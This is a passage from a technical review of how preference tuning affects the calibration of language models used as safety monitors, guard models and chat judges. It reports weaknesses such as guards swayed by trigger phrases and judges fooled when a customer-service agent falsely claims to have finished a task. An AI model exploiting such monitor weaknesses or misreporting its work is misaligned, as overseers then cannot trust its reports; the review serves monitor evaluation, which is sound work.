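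*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) links preference collapse to overconfidence on multiple-choice questions and proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning as a repair. A tuned model strongly favours one of the options A to D, whether or not it is correct. The DPO loss helps explain why. Preference data often contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so the preferred reply wins 100% of the recorded comparisons for that pair. The loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two replies, and a single comparison sets no limit on that gap.

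Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one whose optimum matches people's preferences. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But matching preferences would not necessarily calibrate a monitor. Suppose a text has a 60% chance of being harmful, and nine in ten raters prefer the verdict "harmful" because it is more likely to be correct. A model that exactly matched the raters' preferences would give that verdict a probability of 90%.

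### From chat replies to monitor verdicts

Preference tuning rarely rewards a monitor's verdicts directly, because the comparisons are mostly between replies to ordinary chat requests and few involve judging whether a transcript shows sabotage. The formula describes the replies that training rewards, so applying it to verdicts is an inference. Tuning may still change a monitor's log-odds because verdicts and chat replies depend on the same weights, but not necessarily by the amount or even in the direction that the formula would give. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. That preference may carry over to verdicts, but this has to be measured.

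Even when training does reward replies that contain verdicts, the verdict is often only the first word. The probability of starting with "yes" then depends on everything that might follow:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{yes})}{\pi^*(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no})}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{yes}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{no}]}$$

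The average for each word covers the reference model's replies that begin with that word. When $\beta$ is small, the few replies with the highest rewards dominate the average. "No" can therefore gain probability because a polite, reassuring explanation tends to follow it, even if the raters never cared about the verdict. This change would still affect a monitor whose prompt cuts the reply off after one word.

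Real training also stops short of the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that under idealized training the log-probability ratio between two outcomes changes linearly. Stopping early would then leave a smaller shift, much as a larger $\beta$ would. Numbers like $10^{43}$ are therefore poor predictions of what real models do.

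The error can also go the other way, leaving the model's distribution narrower than the target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two failures, choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the second. If no setting of the model's weights reproduces the optimum, a small $\beta$ pushes training toward solutions that concentrate on a few high-reward replies.

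Xie and colleagues come closest to testing the formula on verdicts. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven question-answering and classification tasks, using supervised training, reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data. The data included questions about whether the model's own answer was correct. For three of the tasks, the confidence was a one-token score for "yes" against "no". AUROC again measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

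| Model in Xie and colleagues | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO both lowered ECE in this experiment, although Xie and colleagues conclude that the two methods degrade confidence. They attribute the drop to better accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. That roughly accounts for the change under reinforcement learning, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but for only part of the larger drop under DPO. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that first round. Supervised training on labelled examples was the only one of the three methods that fixed most of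 the miscalibration.

The starting model's confidence scores look stretched, staying near zero on hard questions and then jumping to nearly one. Xie and colleagues used the scores to decide when to look up extra information for trivia questions, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. Supervised training also improved the average AUROC, which merely rescaling the scores could not have done for a fixed set of answers. On GSM8K, DPO lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629, which suggests that it changed the ranking there. The comparison isn't exact, because the models also gave different answers, and only about 6% to 8% of those answers were wrong.

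## Calibration measured before and after tuning

In March 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI binned the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the tuned model. The two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so tuning had mostly changed the model's confidence.

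An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because it averages the error over all four answer options. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its chosen answers and 75% of them are right. Its probability for the chosen option is 15 points too high. The other three options share 10% of the probability, but one of them is right 25% of the time, so each is about 5 points too low. The average error over the four options is 7.5 points, half the error on the chosen answer. If OpenAI computed ECE from the same points as the plots, the tuned GPT-4 may have been about 15 points overconfident in the answers it picked.

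### Six recent pairs of models

OpenAI's comparison covers only GPT-4 and gives no results for the steps between its two versions. The most useful recent comparison is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, published in June 2026 by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense. They tested the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in its chat template, the fixed format that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant.

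| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
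| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model. With the prompt held fixed, tuning added 13.1 points to ECE on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. The prompts with and without the template differ slightly in wording, so the template may account for less than 2.7 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't say how many questions they used, but it was probably 285. Fifteen of their eighteen accuracies are multiples of 1/285 after rounding, and 285 is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. MMLU comes with five sample questions per subject for use in prompts, so the test may have used those. The three exceptions are all accuracies of tuned Gemma 3 models.

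With so few questions, the accuracy in each bin varies by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. Five of the six base models are therefore about as well calibrated as this test can measure. Most of the increases from tuning are far too large to be due to chance. The template's effect on any single model is less certain, since it ranges from 0.2 to 4.9 points, but it was in the same direction in all six.

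The paper describes computing ECE and Brier scores over all four options, as in OpenAI's plots, but the reported numbers only make sense if they were computed over the chosen answer alone. Tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 with the template. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would score 0.209 over all four options and 0.419 over its chosen answers alone. So the ECEs in the table are probably about twice as large as OpenAI's method would have given.

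If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, the tuned Gemma models were 99% to 100% confident on average, the Qwen models 97%, and the Llama models 86% and 90%. The larger model in each family had the lower ECE, but for Gemma and Qwen this was almost entirely because it made fewer mistakes. In these results, how the developer tuned a model seems to matter more than its size.

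*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar values on multiple-choice questions, with ECEs of 0.108 for tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.238 for tuned Gemma 3 27B. Some tuned models do much better. Xie and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.016 and 0.086 for GLM-4 9B on four classification tasks, but its ECE was 0.315 when it judged its own answers to trivia questions.

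### Judging one answer at a time

Choosing among four letters is not much like monitoring. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a second experiment that was closer to it, in which they showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so the model has to reject most of them.

They compared P(True) with a written percentage and with a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They also varied whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or was supplied by the user. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

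| Version | P(True) | Written percentage | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

P(True) had the lowest ECE in every row, and tuning made all three methods worse under the same prompt. Even P(True) gave poor probabilities after tuning. Always answering 25% would give a Brier score of 0.188. Four of the six base models scored better than that, but when the answer was in the assistant's turn, Llama 3.1 70B was the only tuned model that did, at 0.183.

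Moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's turn raised average confidence by 16 points for P(True), 18 for confidence given as a percentage and 27 for confidence given in words. Since exactly one option is correct, the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average sum was between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. The effect also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, moving the answer raised ECE by 8 to 11 points.

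Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, with higher confidence in the user's answers. However, the experimenters supplied all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers. The answer's position in the chat raised the confidence, perhaps helped by the wording, since the question about percentages and words asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

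This matters for monitors that use P(True), because the usual procedure leaves the verdict in the assistant's turn. Moving the verdict to a new user message adds no overhead and, in these tests, removed about half of the P(True) gap between tuned and base models. A monitor that reads a transcript from the user's message and outputs a one-token score has no earlier answer of its own to be biased toward.

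The results for written percentages seem to conflict with *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), which tested three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning lowered the ECE of written percentages in six of the nine cases. The likely explanation is that each model gave a percentage only for the answer it had chosen. On easy science questions, tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 90% on average and got 82% right, so its ECE was just 0.085. The base model was equally accurate but wrote 49%. Habitually writing 90% does much more harm when three quarters of the answers are wrong, and a monitor's traffic is usually more lopsided than that.

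### Sharper distributions, with some exceptions

Tuning nearly always sharpens the distribution of token probabilities. Proskurina and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, which is 1 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 0 when it puts everything on one. In all nine cases, entropy fell and the ECE of the token probabilities rose. Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU is the clearest example because its accuracy stayed at 72% while its entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13 and its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213.

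Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, whose confidence was spread over a wide range before tuning and clustered near 100% afterwards. They also converted the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B after each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the base and tuned versions chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through most of the network, but the tuned version ended up more confident. Their probabilities diverged abruptly at a middle layer when they chose different answers.

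On questions where the top answer stayed the same after tuning, tuning seems to have stretched the scale of the probabilities, which an operator could undo. This fits a 2022 result in which Anthropic researchers largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration by dividing its logits by one number. The effect is harder to undo on the other questions, because tuning changed which answer ranked first.

There is some evidence that tuning also worsens ranking. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions from each of two factual sets, twelve times per question, and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. They report the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by this measure, though they call it calibration. The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on one set, and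 from 0.778 to 0.681 on the other.

Part of this loss may come from reduced resolution, because a sharpened model more often gives the same answer all twelve times, especially at the sampling temperature of 0.6. When Cox and colleagues spread the twelve samples over six rewordings of each question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model's barely changed. Repeated sampling from one prompt had therefore missed useful information about the chat model's uncertainty. The chat model's AUROC was still lower than the base model's, but the two models gave different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate a change in ranking.

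Tuned models can also be underconfident, mainly in scores other than the one-token score. Proskurina and colleagues found that tuned Qwen2.5-7B got 82.5% of a set of commonsense questions right but wrote an average confidence of 39%. Tuning didn't cause this, since the base model wrote 27% at slightly higher accuracy. On the same questions, the tuned model's token probabilities were close to certainty, with an entropy of only 0.08. An operator who replaced the one-token score with the written one would have gone from scores that were too high to scores that were far too low. Agreement among reasoned answers can also be too low, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on grade-school maths.

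### The dispute over training stages

The six pairs above don't separate the stages of tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) follows one base model, LLaMA-7B, through instruction tuning and then RLHF. It measures calibration on predicting the next token of ordinary text, on naming people and things in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data made it worse still. Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca is too repetitive, and its replies form tighter clusters in their maps. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did much less harm than changing all the weights.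 RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further damage, even after three passes.

Vicuna 33B is another case where instruction tuning alone looks sufficient to make a model overconfident. Its developers made it from a LLaMA base model by supervised training on conversations. On MMLU, the base model's accuracy and average confidence were both 58%. Vicuna's accuracy was 59%, but its average confidence was 76%.

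Other studies attribute miscalibration to preference tuning. In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, the DPO step broke calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* traces overconfidence to preference collapse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) starts from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B and finds that RLHF tends to make models state too much confidence. It attributes this to reward models' bias toward confident replies.

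The conflict is smaller than it looks. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for RLHF, and they found that LoRA protects calibration. They also started RLHF from a model whose calibration had already been damaged by instruction tuning, which left less room for further harm. They measured token probabilities, but a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording would first change what the model writes. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF is harmless in general. Their evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration is fairly good, at least for long training on repetitive data.

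*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which RLHF improved calibration. The paper also uses LLaMA-7B and MMLU, and measures the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. The last column gives the square root of this number in percentage points, which is a typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model in Mukobi and colleagues | Mean squared error | Typical gap |
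|---|---|---|
| LLaMA base model | 0.0212 | 14.6 |
| Base model, then RLHF | 0.0162 | 12.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.0081 | 9.0 |
| Instruction-tuned model, then RLHF | 0.0102 | 10.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model, then SuperHF | 0.0050 | 7.1 |

The improvement in calibration when RLHF started from the base model is a poor counterexample, because that training did not significantly raise the reward and so is weak evidence about what successful RLHF does. When RLHF started from the instruction-tuned model, it did raise the reward, and calibration became slightly worse. The differences are small, and the calibration measure can give a bin with a handful of predictions as much weight as a bin with many.

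In the same table, instruction tuning cut the typical gap from 14.6 to 9.0 points. Zhu and colleagues also found that one pass over the OpenAssistant data left a model better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, though later passes undid the gain. A little instruction tuning may help an old base model handle the question format, and continued training on a small dataset may then make it overconfident.

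SuperHF is a substitute for RLHF. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that reply with the ordinary log loss and a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, SuperHF raised the reward more than RLHF did and still improved calibration. This suggests that training for higher reward need not ruin calibration if the training loss is suitable, though the evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark.

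The choice of reward also affects calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence to rank its answers, and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on maths and multiple-choice questions. Ordinary benchmarks, however, encourage poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards guessing.

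Results for models that also take images as input are mixed. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared earlier and later training stages of LLaVA and Qwen-VL on questions about pictures, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. But LLaVA starts from Vicuna, which is already a chat model, so its "before" version is not a base model in the sense used here.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that only one of the stages causes overconfidence. Either can cause it, and how much depends on the data, the length of training, the loss and the reward. Someone choosing a monitor can rarely find out these details for a commercial model, and would do better to measure the finished model's calibration.

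### From exam questions to harm verdicts

Sharpening probably also affects monitors, because it appears across model families and question types. The task closest in form to monitoring is BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Xie and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.037 and 0.154 on BoolQ for five tuned models, using the probabilities of the two answers.

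The worse-calibrated models were almost as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.817, while GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.826. A monitor has to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, which these AUROCs don't measure.

Exam questions are also a poor test for bias toward one verdict. Developers have no reason to reward the letter B over C, but they do train models to be careful about harm. OpenAI added safety prompts to GPT-4's RLHF, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. Such training might teach a model to recognize harm better, or make it call anything that mentions a weapon harmful. MMLU scores would look the same in both cases. Proskurina and colleagues tested no unsafe prompts and say these need separate evaluation.

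Operators also can't judge a monitor's ECE by the standards of an exam, because harmful texts are much rarer than wrong exam answers. Suppose one text in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor gives a score of 100% to 1% of texts, including every harmful one, and 0% to the rest. Nine in ten of the texts it scores at 100% are harmless, yet its ECE is 0.009, almost as low as that of the GPT-4 base model on MMLU.

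## How reliable the scores of guard models and prompted chat judges are

Developers train a guard model only to decide whether a text is safe, so its probabilities might be better than those of a chat model answering exam questions. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve published guards and their own new guard, LLaDA-Guard, on seven sets of prompts and replies. The published guards' ECEs, averaged over the seven sets, ranged from 0.095 to 0.258. The table shows six of the published guards and LLaDA-Guard.

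| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 50% | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.198 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.258 | 0.63 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.088 | 0.33 |

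AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall. Like AUROC, it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold, which here is a score of 50%.

### Why Qwen3Guard ranks well but is poorly calibrated

Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts by harm better than any other guard, yet six of the other eleven published guards had a lower ECE. The main reason seems to be that its scores are too high. One of the seven sets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of them. When every text is harmless, the ECE of a harm score equals the average score, which was 0.235 for Qwen3Guard. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, its AUPRC was 0.90 but its F1 was only 0.69. Toxic messages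 mostly scored above harmless ones, but 50% was a poor threshold.

Part of the excess probably comes from Lek and colleagues' use of strict mode. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on some of the same sets and got much lower errors. They measured an ECE of 0.045 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.063 on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues measured 0.288 and 0.155 for the same model. The most likely explanation is that Pham and colleagues counted controversial texts as safe. If so, a guard's ECE means little unless we know how the tester turned its labels into a score.

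ShieldGemma 2B errs in the other direction. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless replies, its AUPRC was 0.87 but its F1 was 0.25, because few harmful replies scored above 50%. Refitting the threshold would fix much of this error for both ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

Very confident mistakes are a separate problem. Lek and colleagues counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence and found substantially more from Qwen3Guard than from LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4 looks worse still. Its ECE is unremarkable, but its log loss is 1.69, while a monitor that answered 50% to everything would get 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.127, so at most about 13% of its verdicts can have been both nearly certain and wrong. For so few mistakes to produce so large a loss, the guard must typically have assigned the right label a probability of around one in 100,000 or less when it made them. If an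 operator adds this guard's log-odds to another monitor's, the other monitor can almost never overrule it.

Some of the error also depends on the content, so no threshold can fix it. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies, attached each one to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt, and asked the guards to judge the reply. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's average score rose by 39 percentage points, and the share of replies it flagged rose by 42 points. For WildGuard, the increases were 29 and 31 points. Many guards' scores also jumped from low to near certainty when a single phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the sentence made it harmless.

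Lek and colleagues blame the training objective, because a guard that learns only to predict the final word "safe" or "unsafe" can do well by reacting to telltale phrases. This can't fully explain the results for replies, since ShieldGemma and NemoGuard also learn to predict a verdict and their scores barely moved. Those two guards use separate prompt templates for judging prompts and judging replies.

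LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well a language model can restore them, first with the text labelled unsafe and then with it labelled safe. It uses the difference in log-probability as the log-odds of harm. LLaDA-Guard had the best average ECE, Brier score and log loss. When Lek and colleagues read an ordinary verdict from the same weights, average AUPRC on five sets fell from 0.916 to 0.889. They made this comparison only for AUPRC and F1, so it's unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the scoring method and how much from the training. The method is slower because by default it scores three masked copies of the text under each label.

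### New datasets

Operators usually run a guard on texts unlike those in its training data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied an extreme case, where privacy rules forbid the company to read the messages its guard judges. They trained separate models on labelled data from other sources to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. They used thirteen datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and hidden instructions in documents, holding out each in turn as the test set.

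The best predictor, a fine-tuned Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the guard. Its ECE was between 0.206 and 0.230. Across all fifteen pairings of predictor and guard, ECE ranged from 0.206 to 0.354. Some ranking was poor too, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reaching an AUROC of only 0.554 on Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

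A predictor's ranking can hold up better than its calibration on a new dataset because the guards' accuracy varies so much between datasets. Suppose a predictor was trained on data where a guard is right about 70% of the time, and the new dataset consists of attacks, only 30% of which the guard catches. The predictor's scores may then be 40 points too high on average, but the right verdicts may still score above the wrong ones. Faulkner and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset, so such a shift does not affect it.

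A company could use the ranking to accept the most trustworthy verdicts and send the rest to a stronger model. With the best predictor for each guard, it could accept between 24% and 36% of the verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. But Faulkner and colleagues found the cutoffs for acceptance using labels from the test data. A company that can't read its traffic has no such labels, and with an ECE above 0.2, it can't just accept every verdict scored at 90% instead.

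### A threshold on new kinds of input

Pham and colleagues measured what happens when an operator carries a threshold over. They trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, most of them rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's transcript. They then used held-out cases from the same collection to choose a confidence threshold that let at least 80% of the verdicts stand. The rest would go to a person or a stronger model.

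The new inputs were agent transcripts in an unfamiliar format and two sets in which every example comes with its own policy. On these, only 34%, 42% and 41% of the verdicts passed the threshold. A team that had planned for at most 200 reviews per thousand texts would have had between 580 and 660. The verdicts that passed had F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.88, so the guard could still pick out easy cases, but the operator could no longer control the review workload. From the guard's ECE on these sets, between 0.25 and 0.38, the operator could have seen that something was wrong, but not whether too many verdicts would pass or too few.

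Those figures are for a version trained without the calibration loss that Pham and colleagues propose. The loss compares the guard's confidence on one form of a case with the average probability it gives to the correct label on other forms of the same case. It penalizes confidence above that average twice as heavily as confidence below it. With this loss, 73% to 78% of the verdicts passed and ECE fell to between 0.06 and 0.10, while F1 over all verdicts hardly changed.

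Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested, including specialized ones, had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three sets of new inputs. PolicyGuard-4B had an F1 of 0.88 on the policy benchmark it was built for, but on the agent transcripts its F1 was 0.07 and its ECE was 0.45.

### One-token scores from prompted chat models

A zero-shot monitor has no classification training, so its scores come more directly from the chat model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured these scores for six open-weight chat models, using about 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each model chose between A to flag the text and B to leave it, and Hu read the probabilities of the two letters.

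| Model in Hu | Accuracy | False positive rate | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86% | 19% | 9% | 0.126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 40% | 10% | 0.197 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68% | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |

All six models were overconfident, and ECE here is based on confidence in the verdict, so adding it to accuracy again gives a rough average confidence. The estimate is about 99% for Gemma and both Qwen models, 94% for Mistral, 90% for Llama and 81% for OLMo. For tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it was 86%. Llama was therefore about as confident on safety texts as on MMLU, and its much higher ECE on safety texts reflects lower accuracy.

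Llama flagged nearly everything as harmful, while OLMo missed more than half of the harmful texts. OLMo's overall ECE was still nearly the lowest in the table, but both models' biases are visible when ECE is computed separately for each class. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, and OLMo showed the reverse pattern.

Llama's scores still gave some indication of which verdicts were correct. Hu also measured the error rate when only the most confident verdicts are kept, averaged over every possible share kept. For Llama this was 30%, compared with 46% for all verdicts. Almost all of its verdicts were flags, so its confident flags must have been right more often than its less confident ones. A threshold well above 50% would probably remove many of the false positives.

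Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. According to Weng and colleagues, Hu found that paraphrasing the policy could change a model's false positive rate by as much as 48 percentage points, though the direction of its bias usually stayed the same. Weng and colleagues found similar instability when they reworded the prompt in fifteen ways, without changing the task, for seven models that read images and text. The score for a single input had an average standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input scored at 70% under one prompt could easily get 45% or 95% under another. Inputs whose scores varied more were also misclassified more often.

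With a typical prompt, these models' average confidence was 18 to 34 points above their accuracy. For all seven models on both benchmarks, the typical prompt had a worse log loss than answering 50% every time. The rankings were better than these results suggest, since the average over fifteen prompts had an AUROC of 0.731.

### A judge that could not tell failure from success

Most of the monitors discussed so far ranked texts fairly well but gave poor probabilities. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a case where a judge's scores did not rank the texts either. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B handled simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and completed the task in only 64 of 660 runs. In the others, it usually stopped early or handed the customer to a person, without any error message. The judge, Mistral Small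 24B, read each transcript and wrote a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the run was to have failed.

The judge wrote 100 for 640 runs and 0 for the other 20. All 64 successful runs got 100, and all 20 runs that got 0 had failed. This fixes the AUROC. Each successful run ties with 576 of the 596 failed runs and scores above the remaining 20, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{0.5 \times 576}{596} = 0.483$$

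A finer scale helps only if the model's probabilities already differ in the right direction. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether a useful ranking had been lost in the written numbers, as one was lost to rounding in the earlier example with eight texts. They asked the same model for a yes or no and read the one-token score. The scores took 642 distinct values, so saturation was no longer a problem, but AUROC fell to 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. The average score was 95.5% for successful runs and 93.7% for failed ones.

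The judge's average score was about 94%, close to the 90% of runs that had failed, so an operator who compared only those two figures might have thought the judge was well calibrated. But it also gave successful runs scores above 90%, so its scores would presumably stay that high for a better agent that failed in only 5% of its runs.

Naagarajan and Streif argue that the transcripts don't show whether a run succeeded, since success depends on the final state of a database, some tasks require no change to it, and a successful run can end in the same polite handoff as a failed one. This is only partly convincing, because counting the steps in a transcript gave an AUROC of 0.716. Failed runs tended to be longer, at least in the airline tasks, but a zero-shot judge had no way to know that. A detector that compared the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs did better, with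 an AUROC of 0.787.

This was one judge with one prompt, but Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found something similar with five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini. The judges had to detect runs in which a customer-service agent wrongly reported finishing a task. Advani tried five prompts with each judge and, in a further test, gave them the full specification of the task. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65. The judges seem to have relied on the agent's closing message. When it contained phrases like "successfully" or "has been processed", their scores for completion were 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the agent had done the work.

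A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that it had not seen in training, and Advani concludes that such classifiers should replace chat judges for the first sorting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and Advani identified the false claims by searching for the same phrases that mislead the judges. But the classifier also outperformed the judges on a second benchmark, where the agents wrote no closing message and recorded success or failure in a database. The judges read only the sequence of the agents' calls to other programs, and the best judge reached 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the classifier.

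Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may judge such runs better. An operator whose judge gives nearly every run the same score would do well to measure AUROC on a few dozen labelled runs before working on the scale.

### Whether preference tuning is to blame

These results don't establish that preference tuning does further harm. Developers train guard models on thousands of labelled texts, often starting from a model that has already been through instruction or preference tuning. Poor calibration could come from any of these stages, or from a mismatch between the training data and the test. Separating the causes would require testing the matching base model on the same texts, which none of the studies in this section did.

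Some results show that miscalibration can occur without preference tuning. One of the predictors that Faulkner and colleagues trained was a small neural network that took a numerical summary of each text as input. It was trained from scratch with log loss, and its ECE on unseen datasets was still between 0.25 and 0.28. Pham and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 on ordinary prompts and replies, and between 0.39 and 0.49 on the new kinds of input. The weights were identical, so their training history can't explain the difference. For comparison, tuning raised ECE on MMLU by 13 points on average.

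Classification training may even help on familiar material. Hu ran four guard models on the same texts as the chat models, and the guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms. But several missed more harm of kinds their documentation doesn't cover. An earlier audit of nine guards, which Hu cites, found that guards can be overconfident too.

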